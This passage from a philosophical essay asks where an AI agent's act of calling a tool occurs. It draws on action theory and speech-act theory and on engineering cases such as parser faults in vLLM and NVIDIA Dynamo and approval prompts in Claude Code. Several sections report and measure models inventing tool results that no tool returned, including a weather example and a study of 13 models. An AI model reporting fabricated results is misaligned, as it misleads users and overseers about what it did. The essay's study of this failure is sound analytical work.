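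Setiya's reply to Thompson offers a better defence of treating the call as the basic action. He argues that the person did not push the stone to β intentionally, because they didn't care whether it passed through β. Reaching β was a foreseen consequence of the push, not a means to its end. The boundaries between tokens seem to matter even less to calling a tool. They depend on the model's fixed vocabulary, and the same characters can divide in more than one way. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *VerlTool*, a framework for training models to use tools. If software tokenises the end of a block of Python code and the start of its result separately, the boundary between them survives. If it joins the two strings first, some symbols from either side can merge into one token. A token can therefore contain both the model's writing and the tool's output, which makes it a poor candidate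 for the agent's basic act.

Jennifer Hornsby bases her reply on what people can count. In *Actions and Activity* (2012), she compares activity to stuff such as beer. There can be beer in the fridge without any particular number of beers, and strolling can be going on without any particular number of strolls. If every part of a stroll were a stroll, nobody could say how many there had been. According to Small, she later used this point against Thompson, arguing that arbitrary stretches of pushing are not actions. A push to the top of a hill is an action because its goal determines when it is complete.

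A tool call also has a point at which it is complete, and writing that the token limit cuts off before then is only part of the way to a call. But part of Hornsby's reply is weaker here, since anyone can count the tokens in a call. Her defender would have to add that countable parts need not be separate actions, just as signing is normally one act even though people can count the letters in a signature.

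Douglas Lavin raises a different worry about basic actions. If someone performs a basic action without intentionally doing anything else, the action must unfold through events that merely happen, and the person seems to be a bystander to those events. The worry may look worse for a language model, because a sampling routine picks each token, often partly at random.

Small takes Lavin's argument seriously but keeps the idea of basic action. He proposes that skilled action has its own kind of means-end structure, even though the agent doesn't deliberate about the parts. A tool call may have a similar structure. After the model has written cancel_event, the schema makes an event_id argument more likely to follow, and the calendar in the prompt makes evt_1500 a likely value. Each part fits what came before and the purpose of the call, even if there was no separate decision to write it.

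### Are only mental acts basic?

Some philosophers think the basic act is further inside the agent. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn imagines a paralysed patient who tries to move an arm when a physiotherapist asks, but the arm stays still. McGinn suggests that Davidson should have said we never do more than try. James Montmarquet, in an objection Fink discusses, argues that even successfully raising an arm isn't basic, because the person must first bring about brain events and muscle contractions.

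Fink replies that "moving my finger" is ambiguous between my causing the finger to move and the finger's motion. If Davidson meant the causing, he can call it basic without confusing it with its effect. The reply succeeds, but it makes the basic action partly internal, because Fink describes the causing as "bringing about internal events". "Emission" has the same ambiguity, since it could mean the model's producing the text or the text's appearing. If the act is the producing, much of it occurs in the network, where the decision view also places the act. The two views still differ about timing, because the choice to call a tool may be settled by the first token, while producing the call takes another run of the network for every token until the call is complete.

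Hornsby once argued that actions occur inside the body, but her later *Actions and Activity* rejects an assumption behind that view and so offers a way to avoid placing the act inside. On her later account, when a woman raises her arm, she is causing it to rise the whole time. Her action is one stretch of activity, with no hidden event that finishes before the visible one starts. Text generation fits this description quite well, because the inner computation and the outer text develop together, token by token.

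The sampling routine is harder to fit into the emission view, because it is ordinary software that turns the network's probabilities into a token. If the model's contribution ends where ordinary software begins, the model never emits anything. A defender of the view can treat the sampler as part of the model, as muscles are part of a body, but then has to explain why the harness isn't part of it too. One answer is that the sampler only picks among tokens to which the network has assigned probabilities, while the harness performs an operation that the network cannot perform.

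### Where the call ends

Once the queen has moved her hand, the poison acts without her, and nobody has to mark where her action ends. A language model's output has no such natural boundary because the call and the tool's result are both text, so a model can finish a call and go straight on to write a result for it.

Two mechanisms commonly stop generation at the end of a call. A stop token is a vocabulary entry that ends generation when the model produces it. A stop sequence is a string chosen by the developer that ends generation when it appears in the output. The software stops generation in both cases, but a model can learn to end a call with a stop token. Jiang and colleagues assign each tool a set of stop tokens, such as the tag that closes a search query. When the model produces one, the framework sends the text to a tool server and adds the result to the conversation. During training,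 the framework leaves the result's tokens out of the calculation that updates the model, because the model did not write them.

Older harnesses often relied on stop sequences. The ReAct format, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation, which is supposed to come from a tool. In an example from Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, part of a course on AI agents, Llama 4 Scout was asked about the weather in London and wrote a well-formed request to a weather tool. Although no tool had run, it then wrote its own observation, that the city was partly cloudy and 12°C, and gave this as its final answer.

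The course fixes this by making "Observation:" a stop sequence. Generation ends after the request, the developer runs the function, and the model continues from the real result. In the first run, the model was arguably following its instructions when it wrote the observation itself. The prompt always required a format that included an observation, and described the observation as the result of the action without specifying who would supply it.

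Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often models report results from tools that never ran. He gave 13 models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools in a ReAct-style harness with no stop sequence. If a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs reported a tool's result although no tool had run. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule that detected invented results missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. Most of the models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-2.0-Flash, so the rates may not hold for current models.

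The cause was usually that the model kept writing instead of waiting for the tool result. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model got no tool result, it had written both an action and a final answer before the harness could respond. Gurram calls the invented results "a joint product of model and harness". Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its native function-calling format. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping to wait for the result, because the ReAct prompt also left out the tools' parameter schemas.

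Some models did hand control to the harness without a stop sequence. GPT-4o got a tool call executed in all 50 of its runs, and Qwen2.5-7B in 199 of its 200. The harness runs a call only when the output has no final answer, so the model must have ended at least one output in each of those runs without adding one. A model can therefore have the ability to mark the handover itself, but this experiment shows that a model can write a plausible call without that ability.

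Even a stop sequence doesn't always work. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool failures, cites a bug report in which a model "ignores" the stop sequence "Observation:" and invents a tool's response. Since software enforces stop sequences, it's more likely that the serving software didn't apply the setting or that the model's wording didn't match the string.

A model that invents a result has not necessarily missed the handover to the tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied cases in which the model made a well-formed call and the tool's response contained nothing usable. Models still commonly made up the value the user had asked for, and whether they did depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure. Control had passed to the tool and back, so the fault lay in what the model did with the response.

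Missed handovers are the main difficulty for the emission view, which holds that the act is writing the call. In the London example, the model wrote the same request with and without the stop sequence. The request was a complete output that the developer could act on when the stop sequence was set, but the opening of a made-up exchange when it wasn't. A defender of the view has to say either that the model performed the same act both times or that a setting in the developer's code helped determine what the model did.

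## Parsing: what makes a string of text count as a call

In the London weather example, the same request was a finished output under one setting of the developer's software and the start of an invented exchange under another. The text alone may therefore not determine whether a model has called a tool. On the parsing view, a string becomes a call when a parser recognises it as one, and the agent acts at that point.

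### How a parser finds a call

Language models write calls in different formats. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, part of the manual for a system that serves language models, lists 19 parser names, and whoever starts the server picks one with a command-line option. Many formats put JSON, the notation of the calendar example, between a pair of tags. Llama 4 writes its calls as a Python list, and Gemma 4 uses its own grammar.

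Kimi K2 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. It would write the call that cancels the 3 pm meeting roughly as follows. The words in parentheses stand for markers, each a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the line breaks are only for readability.

```
(calls section opens)
(call opens) functions.cancel_event:0
(arguments open) {"event_id": "evt_1500"}
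(call closes)
(calls section closes)
```

The text after "call opens" is the call's identifier, which contains the tool's name and a running number. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a parser for this format with public source code. Given a complete response, it works like this:

1. It searches for the marker that opens the calls section. If the marker is missing, the whole response is ordinary text.
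2. It searches for every stretch that has an opening marker, an identifier, the arguments marker, some text and a closing marker, in that order.
3. It splits each identifier at the dot and the colon and takes the piece in between as the tool's name, so functions.cancel_event:0 gives cancel_event.
4. It builds a structured record of each call and keeps any text before the calls section as the message to the user.

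If an error occurs while the parser is extracting the calls, it discards all of them and returns the entire response as ordinary text, so one bad identifier can cause a valid call next to it to be lost.

None of these steps checks whether cancel_event exists or whether the arguments fit its schema. That check comes later, so a string can count as a call here and still be malformed.

The parser can mark a response as having called tools but return an empty list of calls. This happens when the token limit cuts the response off after the calls section has opened but before the call closes, so the parser finds the section but no complete call. It also happens when the model spreads its JSON over several lines, because the search pattern doesn't allow line breaks inside the arguments, although JSON does.

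OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format named Harmony, in which every message has a header. In Harmony, the call to cancel the meeting would have these parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Role | assistant |
| Channel | commentary |
| Recipient | functions.cancel_event |
| Content type | JSON |
| Body | {"event_id": "evt_1500"} |

A marker at the end shows that the message is a call. The channel separates kinds of output, with "analysis" for reasoning and "final" for the answer. According to OpenAI, the system message should state that calls to the developer's functions must go to the commentary channel. But that channel also carries remarks to the user. In an example from a discussion of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the model first sends a commentary message with no recipient, announcing that it will call get_weather for Tokyo. It then makes the call in a second commentary message, which has functions.get_weather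 as its recipient.

### Goldman's driver

Davidson holds that people perform one action under many descriptions. On a rival view, the conventional consequences of a movement belong to separate actions that are "generated by" it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The idea of generation comes from Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). In *Actions and Other Events* (1989), Pfeifer sets out the theory and defends Davidson's view against it.

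Goldman defines an act as an agent's exemplifying a property at a time. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so someone who turns on a light by flipping a switch performs two acts. Goldman needs a relation to connect the two acts, and he distinguishes several kinds. Flipping the switch causally generates turning on the light, because it causes the light to go on. Another kind requires only the right circumstances, with no further effect. If George has just jumped six feet, someone who jumps three inches further has outjumped him.

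Conventional generation needs a rule. A driver extends an arm out of the car window, and because a rule says that this counts as signalling a turn, the driver has also signalled. In general:

A done in C, together with the rule that A in C counts as A′, guarantees A′

Goldman was writing about people, but the definition applies easily to tool calls. A is writing a certain string, and A′ is calling cancel_event. The rule is the format, and the circumstances C include the fact that the developer offered that tool and connected the model to software that handles calls.

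A string that triggers a tool call in an agent would call nothing in a novel, which is a good reason to think that something outside the model turns text into a call. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API to Complete Tool Calls* describes tool calls as letting the model go beyond "talking" to "doing", but the model produces tokens in both cases, and only the surrounding software treats them differently.

But Goldman's theory doesn't support the parsing view's claim about timing. As Pfeifer notes, Goldman requires that neither of the two acts come after the other. The driver signals while extending the arm, even if the driver behind only looks up a second later. By the same reasoning, the model calls the tool as it writes the text, and the parser only detects the call.

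Anyone who places the act at parsing needs a convention under which a tool call is complete only when the parser accepts it. In an auction, buying works this way but bidding does not. A bidder has bought the painting only when the hammer falls, but has made a bid as soon as the auctioneer could see the raised hand. If calling a tool is like bidding, the parser's acceptance is a response to something the model has already done.

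Goldman thinks the driver signals by raising an arm and not the other way round. Pfeifer argues that, in the right setting, the driver can also raise an arm by signalling. A model that has practised calling tools may likewise be able to produce exactly the right string only by calling the tool, much as the baseball pitcher can move her hands in the right way only by pitching. In that case, calling would not be an extra status that software adds to finished text.

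### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and compared it with Moonshot AI's own service. The benchmark consisted of 4,000 requests, some of which called for a tool.

| | Moonshot AI's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls triggered | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
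| Successful calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

On a simple reading of the parsing view, the agent acted 1,286 times on one company's servers and 218 times on the engineer's. But the engineer found three separate faults, two of which were unrelated to parsing.

The most damaging fault removed the text that marks the start of the model's reply. Before a model runs, software uses a chat template supplied by the model's developer to format the conversation as one string. Kimi K2's template has an option that adds this marker to the end of the string. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options the model's code explicitly declares. Kimi K2's code accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it, and the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation in plain text. When the engineer built the prompt separately and sent it as a finished string,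 most of the failures disappeared.

Another fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. The message with that call often had no other text, and vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the structure's code into the prompt, just before the call.

The remaining fault was the only one in the parser. The model sometimes wrote a call with the identifier search:2 where Moonshot AI's format requires functions.search:2. vLLM's search pattern accepted the short form, but the next line of code tried to read the text after the dot and raised an error because there was no dot. The parser then discarded the whole call, although the tool and arguments were clear from the text.

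The missing marker and the stray code disturbed the model's decision to make a call. With a corrupted prompt, the model often wrote no call, so it didn't act under the decision, emission or parsing view. This fits the finding that Qwen3-8B's tendency to open a call depends heavily on the format text in its prompt. The views give different answers only for the calls with short identifiers, which the model decided on and wrote but the parser discarded.

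Nobody can tell from the published figures how many calls that was. In vLLM's first run, 3,705 responses stopped without a recognised call, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot AI's service. The difference of 1,026 must include the replies in plain text and probably also includes discarded calls, since the parser returns those as ordinary text. The engineer names the missing marker as the main cause, so the jump from 218 to 1,007 is mostly evidence about how prompts affect decisions.

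The prompt also partly caused the parser's fault. The Kimi team explained that the model tends to copy identifiers from earlier in the conversation, and a history from another system may contain short ones such as search:0. Moonshot AI's service renames all such identifiers before the model runs. Fixing the prompt also made short identifiers less common on vLLM.

After the repairs, vLLM triggered slightly more calls than Moonshot AI's service. About 18% of vLLM's calls came where the benchmark expected none, and the model missed about 15% of the calls it should have made. The engineer found that many of the 318 calls that failed validation named tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the chat. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which stops the model from naming a tool that isn't on offer.

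### Model faults and parser faults

CaryH, a Hugging Face user, ran into a similar problem with Kimi's format on an earlier version of vLLM. CaryH reported that the model printed a complete request for the weather in Beijing "instead of actually invoking the get_weather function". That description is natural, but it wrongly blames the model, which would have written exactly the same text if the call had gone through.

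Developers often can't tell where such a fault lies. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* warns that models and parsers "produce indistinguishable failures from the response side". It recommends an option that adds the model's raw tokens to the response, so that engineers can compare them with the parser's output. Moonshot AI released its own testing tools for a similar reason. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company worries that users will mistake errors in other companies' software for defects in its models.

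NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) tries to separate the two. In June 2026, NVIDIA sent test requests to seven models through the 1.2.0 release of Dynamo and through a newer development version. It then sorted the failures into those that Dynamo probably caused, including timeouts, and those that probably came from the model or the engine running it. These are the results for four of the models:

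| Model | Release: Dynamo faults | Release: other faults | Newer version: Dynamo faults | Newer version: other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 2 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 46 | 2 of 46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

Kimi K2.6 went from 22 failures to 2 when NVIDIA changed its software. Of the 21 faults on Dynamo's side, 3 were timeouts and 18 arose in parsing or in how Dynamo packaged the output. Both remaining failures came from one task, a search through several web pages, where the model asked a question instead of starting work. By contrast, the newer software made no difference to GPT-OSS 120B. Most of that model's failures were errors such as answering a sum in prose or making one call when the prompt asked for several.

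NVIDIA's sorting of the failures is approximate. It labels the parser and model categories only "likely", and its count of other faults can include cases that still need inspection. Four MiniMax 2.7 failures that NVIDIA had not blamed on Dynamo disappeared, probably in part because of chance or some other change in the software.

Still, the exercise makes sense only if a model can call a tool without the parser detecting it. If text became a call only when a parser accepted it, no parser could miss a call, and the 18 faults with Kimi K2.6 would be cases where the model failed to call anything. A defender of the parsing view could reasonably reply that a parser makes a mistake when it departs from the published format, just as an umpire can get a decision wrong under the rules. But this reply gives up the claim that the act takes place at parsing, because it means the text is a call by virtue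 of the format, which was already in force when the model wrote it.

### Using a call and mentioning one

Philosophers of language distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the name of the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. Written English normally marks a mention with quotation marks, and a reader who misses them will misunderstand the sentence. Parsers make the same kind of mistake when they treat a tool call that the text only mentions as one to execute.

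NVIDIA's tests include requests in which an argument has to contain text that looks like a marker. Gemma 4 produced a structured call with a database query as its argument, but the query broke off just before the marker-like text. Such text was also not preserved intact in the tests of GLM 5.1 and MiniMax 2.7. The software apparently treated a marker mentioned inside an argument as a real marker. If someone asked an assistant to save a note on how Kimi K2 closes its calls, a parser with this fault might end the call partway through the note.

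Parsers can also mishandle an ordinary answer that quotes a call's opening marker. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo's newer generation of parsers can still cut off the rest of such an answer, so an assistant explaining the format to a programmer could lose the end of its explanation.

Tokens offer a partial way to tell a real call from a quoted one. A model can produce the opening marker as a single special token, or spell out the same characters in several ordinary tokens, as it might when quoting the marker. vLLM looks for the special token when it streams a Kimi K2 response, but for the characters when it processes a complete response. Suppose a user asks what a call to cancel_event looks like, and the assistant spells out an example containing evt_1500, the ID of the 3 pm meeting. The parser could treat the example as text if the application asked for streaming, but as a request to cancel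 the meeting if it didn't.

If the harness then deleted the meeting, the assistant's text would have caused the cancellation, but it would be odd to say that the assistant had called the tool, because it was answering a question about calls. So a parser's acceptance isn't enough to make text a call, unless an agent can call a tool by giving an example of a call.

Call syntax that appears in a model's reasoning is harder to classify. In Dynamo 1.2.0, Kimi K2.6's calls sometimes ended up in the reasoning text instead of becoming structured calls. NVIDIA counts these as faults in its own software, which means that the model was using the syntax to make calls and Dynamo put them in the wrong place. The boundary between reasoning and answer also depends partly on a setting. NVIDIA's *dynamo-llm* warns that the wrong value makes the software label Kimi K2.5's final answer as reasoning, without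 any error message.

But a model can also draft a call in its reasoning and then decide against it. A parser that ran every call it found there would execute calls the model had abandoned. Telling a draft from a call that the model meant to make but wrote in the wrong place takes some understanding of what the model was doing with the text, which a search for markers can't provide.

### When software repairs a call

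The engineer who found the fault proposed making vLLM's parser more tolerant, which would have kept the call with the identifier search:2. This change seems harmless because the tool's name and the search terms still come from the model. The parser would only be accepting a missing prefix, much as a clerk can accept a form with the date in the wrong format without choosing anything on the applicant's behalf.

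*Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on the forum of the agent framework LangChain, describes a bolder repair. A developer had used gpt-oss-120b to build an assistant that searches a software manual. Asked what had changed since version 8.0, the model searched for the release notes of version 8.5, then 9.0. Later it wrote a complete request for the version 10.0 notes, but on the analysis channel. The harness treated this text as the final answer and ended the run.

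The developer's solution was a wrapper that searches the model's output for anything that looks like a Harmony call. When it finds one, it builds a structured call with a new identifier, deletes the raw text from the visible answer and lets the harness run the tool. Another participant in the thread insisted that the model was at fault, because LangChain only passes along the model's output. The text did break the format under OpenAI's rule about channels.

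The repaired call very probably reflects the model's own choice. It names a real tool and ends with the marker that closes a call, which the model would have had little reason to write if it had only been considering the search. The number 10.0 in the argument continues the series of version numbers, and the wrapper did not supply it.

The wrapper doesn't use any of that evidence. It would also convert a quoted example in an answer if the example contained the right markers and valid arguments. The model would then have written every detail of the call without deciding to make it, and the wrapper would have done more than correct the format, because it would have turned text into an action.

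Other repairs could change the content. If the model called cancel_event without an event_id and the harness filled in the next meeting on the calendar, the model would have chosen to cancel an event, but a rule in the harness would have determined which one. The cancellation would then be partly the work of whoever wrote that rule. How far a repaired call expresses the model's choice therefore depends on what the software added, even if the parser accepts the result.

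### Ballots, signatures and software updates

On the parsing view, the same output from the same model can be an act or not depending on which version of the software is running. Operators of Dynamo can choose between the two generations of parsers by changing one setting from 1 to 2. It seems strange that this could change what the agent did when the network's computation and the text are identical.

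Suppose an operator keeps a year of raw output, repairs the parser, runs it over the archive and finds a discarded call from last March. It is more natural to say that the agent made the call in March and nobody noticed until now than to say that the agent has just acted, perhaps months after the operator stopped running the model. The second description follows from the view that an agent acts when a parser recognises its call.

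A defender can answer that many human acts depend on outside rules in the same way. Marking a cross on a piece of paper counts as voting in a polling station but not in a classroom exercise. A person can order a bank to pay by signing a cheque but not by signing a napkin. People still regard voting and signing a cheque as real acts, even though the same hand movements wouldn't count as those acts elsewhere.

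This answers the objection that an act can't depend on anything outside the agent, but it doesn't support the claim about timing. If a scanner misreads a valid ballot, the voter has still voted, and a recount can correct the error. A new electoral law also doesn't turn last year's spoiled ballots into votes. Whether a ballot counts as a vote depends on the rules in force when the voter marks it, even if a machine later misapplies them.

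The rules for tool calls are often much less clear than the rules for ballots. Moonshot AI documents the format of its identifiers, and by that standard vLLM's parser correctly rejected search:2. Yet vLLM describes the rejected text as a "valid tool call". The engineer was evidently applying a looser standard, which requires only that the text identify a tool and its arguments. The parsing view is most plausible where nobody has written down what counts as a call, because the parser's code may then be the only rule. Even then, the code was already installed when the model wrote the text, so the rule existed before the parsing.

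A rule that applies at the time of writing also resolves the difficulty about the London weather request. The model wrote the request the same way with and without the stop sequence, just as a driver and a passenger can put an arm out of the window in the same way. The stop sequence was one of the circumstances in which that writing counted as a call. A driver normally knows who is driving, but a model's prompt may show the format for calls without indicating which parser, if any, will process the output. The model could then call a tool, or fail to, without having the information to tell which it had done.

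## Execution by outside code: limb, instrument or second party

After the parser has recognised a valid call to cancel_event, the 3 pm meeting stays on the calendar until code outside the model runs. That code could be part of the agent, as a hand is part of a person. It could be something the agent uses, like a hammer. Or it could belong to another party who does what the agent asks. Which of these is right affects where the act occurs, because a person's acts normally include their own movements but not what other people do at their request. The arguments for all three views mostly extend older ideas to this new case.

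### The executing code as a limb

In their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. An effector is a part through which an agent changes its surroundings, such as a person's hands or a robot's motors. On this definition, an agent without effectors could not act. A language model with no tools can't change a calendar, so if the assistant has an effector, cancel_event is the obvious candidate. Running the function would then be the assistant's own movement, and the act would occur at execution.

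Recent surveys also group software tools with robot bodies. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an action component that allows an agent "to actually change its environment". This component covers calls to programming interfaces, model-written code, control of a computer's screen, and control of a physical body. Most people would call a gripper the robot's hand, even though separate software turns the robot's commands into electric current for the motors. If that software doesn't stop the gripper from being part of the robot, it is hard to see why the harness should stop cancel_event from being part of the assistant.

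But Russell and Norvig also say that a software agent's actions are encoded bit strings. A tool call is an encoded string, so their example suggests that the action is emitting the string, and it leaves open whether the software that reads the string belongs to the agent or to its environment. The words "one can view as" in their definition also allow the agent's boundary to be drawn in different places. An engineer building a calendar assistant may count the model and the harness together as the agent, while another who is testing the model may treat the harness as part of its environment. Both are using the definition correctly, so they can't use it to determine where the agent really ends.

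The limb reading is also awkward for tools that run on someone else's computer. A calendar company's server may handle calls from thousands of assistants, and it would be strange for one server to be a limb of all of them.

### The executing code as an instrument

If the code is more like a hammer than a hand, a shared server is no problem, because many people can use the same instrument. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through programs, similarly describes code as an "action interface" that converts a model's output into operations such as tool calls or robot control.

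The best argument for this reading is a comparison with a person cancelling the meeting. Suppose the user clicks a button in the calendar application, and the click runs the same cancel_event function with the same identifier. The user cancelled the meeting, using the application. Nobody would say that the function is part of the user's body, or that the user only asked for a cancellation and the application carried it out. If the assistant sets off the same function by writing a call, the natural description is that the assistant cancelled the meeting in the same way.

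Joel Feinberg called this way of describing an act by its consequences the "accordion effect", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The chain of consequences can run through any amount of wiring.

On Davidson's view, the act would still be the writing of the call. Others might include the instrument's operation in the act, since a carpenter hasn't finished hammering in a nail until the hammer lands. On both views, the assistant is the only one acting.

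The comparison with the button assumes that the assistant is an agent. A person who clicks a button clearly has intentions, but the evidence that a model has them is mixed. The argument shows that outside code is no obstacle to saying the assistant cancelled the meeting, but there may be others.

### The executing code as a second party

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states, "An LLM cannot act; it can only produce text." The paper explains that the surrounding system holds the code, the addresses of the services and the credentials. A calendar service, for example, therefore receives a login that the model never had. On this account, the model resembles a visitor who has no key and has to ask the porter to open a door.

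Suppliers often write about tools in this way. Anthropic summarises the process as "the model asks, you execute". OpenAI's guide is less consistent. It describes functions as a way for an application to "take actions suggested by the model", which implies that the developer is free to do nothing, but it also tells developers that they must execute a function when the model calls it.

Credentials show whose authority covers a transaction, but not necessarily who carries it out. For example, an employee who pays for lunch with a company card has bought lunch, although the account belongs to the company.

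Speech act theory, which began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, describes asking more precisely by treating utterances as acts. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) distinguishes three aspects of an utterance: its content (locution), what the speaker means to do by it (illocution), and its effect on the hearer (perlocution). A speaker can say "The window is open" to inform someone, to ask them to close the window, or to warn them about the cold.

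John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, puts requests and orders in one class, directives, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. He writes their structure like this:

! ↑ W (H does A)

The exclamation mark stands for the attempt, and the arrow means that the world is supposed to change to match the words. W is the speaker's desire, which a directive expresses even if the speaker is insincere. The parentheses contain the content, that hearer H will do action A. If a tool call is a directive, H is the harness and A is cancelling evt_1500.

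The world-to-word direction of fit suits tool calls well. Searle explains direction of fit with Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man brings home pork chops when the list said bacon, the detective can correct his own record by changing a word, but the shopper can't fix his mistake by editing the list. A tool call is like the shopping list, so if the harness deletes the wrong meeting, the error is in the deletion. The result the harness returns is more like the detective's record.

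But intentions relate to the world in the same way. If someone means to cancel one meeting but clicks on another, the mistake is in what they did, and changing their mind afterwards won't correct it. So the arrow can't show that a call is a request rather than the start of the agent's own movement.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two older languages for messages between programs, KQML and FIPA-ACL, that label each message with the kind of speech act it performs, such as "inform", "request", "agree" or "propose". One program can send a request and another can reply that it agrees. The tool-call formats of Anthropic and OpenAI have a call and a result, but no separate message in which the executor agrees to act. That is some evidence that their designers did not expect the executor to decide whether to act.

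### Could the executor have refused?

Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Semantical analysis of English illocutionary verbs*, separate directives by whether the hearer may refuse. A request allows refusal. Telling someone to do something does not, and ordering or commanding also invokes a position of power or authority. Suggesting is a weak directive. In Searle's example, a general who asks a private to clean up a room has probably given an order, while a private who asks the general has probably made a request or a suggestion.

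These differences concern what the speaker's words allow. A private can still disobey a general and be punished for it. Both orders and requests seem to need a hearer who could choose not to comply, which is why a driver who turns the ignition key hasn't ordered the car to start.

That suggests testing whether the executing code could decline a valid call. OpenAI's sample program for a horoscope tool can't. It compares the name in the call with "get_horoscope" and, if they match, runs the function on the arguments. A dispatcher that runs every valid call has no discretion, so writing a call for it is neither a request nor an order, despite the wording in the manuals, and the executing code must be a limb or an instrument.

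The test also gives sensible results for people. If one man opens a door by shoving another man against it, he uses the second man much as he might have used a chair. The second man has no chance to decline, so he does not open the door at the first man's request.

Discretion doesn't distinguish a limb from an instrument, since neither a hand nor a hammer can refuse. It is also hard to apply when a second language model reviews each call. The reviewer can block a call on grounds that nobody wrote down in advance, but whether blocking counts as refusing depends on the same disputed questions about agency that arise for the first model.

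A call that always runs might instead be what Searle calls a declaration, in which saying something makes it so, as with "I resign" or "You're fired". Someone with the right standing can cancel a meeting this way by announcing that it is off. But a successful declaration changes the status of a person or thing by itself, under the rules of some institution. The call to cancel_event has to set off a further process, and the meeting stays on the calendar if the service is down. If a company adopted a rule that meetings are off as soon as its assistant issues the call, the call would be a declaration and the calendar would only record the change.

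### What an approval prompt adds

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a person can intervene between a call and its execution. Users can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or ask for confirmation each time. Anthropic explains that the software enforces these rules itself, checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Instructions in the prompt affect what Claude "tries to do", but not what the software permits.

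If a person answers No to a prompt and adds a comment, the software sends the comment to Claude as the reason, and Claude continues working. In the main conversation, a No without a comment ends the turn, according to Anthropic. Developers who build their own applications on the same software can also have their code approve a call with changes, for example by cleaning up a file path before the tool runs.

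The user can also choose a mode that skips most of these prompts. Deny rules still apply, and Anthropic lists some actions that no mode approves automatically. The same call can therefore run immediately on one user's computer and wait for approval on another's.

An approval prompt looks like a request because the person can say no, but there is more than one kind of request. In *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, Caponetto (2023) distinguishes a simple request, such as "Would you take out the trash, please?", from a request for permission, such as "Can I borrow your laptop for a second?" She tells them apart by who will act if the answer is yes. Someone who agrees to take out the trash has to do it, while someone who agrees to lend a laptop only gives the other person the right to use it.

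By this test, an approval prompt is a request for permission. When a person approves the call to cancel_event, the harness, not the person, deletes the meeting. After approval, the executing code has no more discretion than a dispatcher that runs calls without approval. The approver controls whether the call is executed, but the code that executes it is still a limb or an instrument.

The assistant would be making a simple request if the harness forwarded its call to a human secretary who deleted the meeting by hand. That gives three possible arrangements in which the model writes exactly the same text, with the identifier evt_1500:

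| What the harness does with the call | What the model's emission is | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it at once | A movement, or the use of an instrument | The assistant cancelled the meeting |
| Runs it if the user approves | A request for permission, then the same as above | The assistant cancelled the meeting with permission |
| Forwards it to a secretary | A simple request | The secretary cancelled the meeting for the assistant |

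In the second arrangement, though, the model may not be what makes the request. Claude Code gives the model a separate tool, AskUserQuestion, for asking the user questions. Anthropic sends both kinds of call to the same piece of the developer's code, but with AskUserQuestion the model writes the question itself, whereas with cancel_event it writes a cancellation, which the harness turns into a question. Similarly, a child who reaches for a biscuit hasn't asked for one, even if a parent stops the child and asks whether they would like it.

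Whether writing the call counts as making a request might depend on the model's prompt. If the prompt includes the information that the user reviews every cancellation, writing the call is closer to knowingly asking. If the prompt contains nothing about approval, the model can't tell whether the harness will ask the user first, at least until an answer comes back. The call would then be a request only in the sense that the harness treats it as one.

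Caponetto adds that the person who grants permission must have authority over the activity, a condition that approval software doesn't usually enforce. Clare can't give permission to borrow Anna's laptop. Likewise, if a colleague with no say over the calendar clicks Yes at the user's desk, the function will run, but nobody entitled to permit the cancellation has done so.

Two other features of these systems complicate the test. The option to approve with changes lets a person do more than permit a call. If the approver replaces evt_1500 with the identifier of the 4 pm meeting, the harness cancels a meeting that the approver chose and that was never in the model's call. A deny rule blocks a call without anyone considering it at the time. One could regard the rule as an obstacle, like a locked door. One could also regard it as a refusal that its author gave in advance, since Caponetto allows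 that a refusal can sometimes come before the request it answers.

### Frankfurt's driver and the idle model

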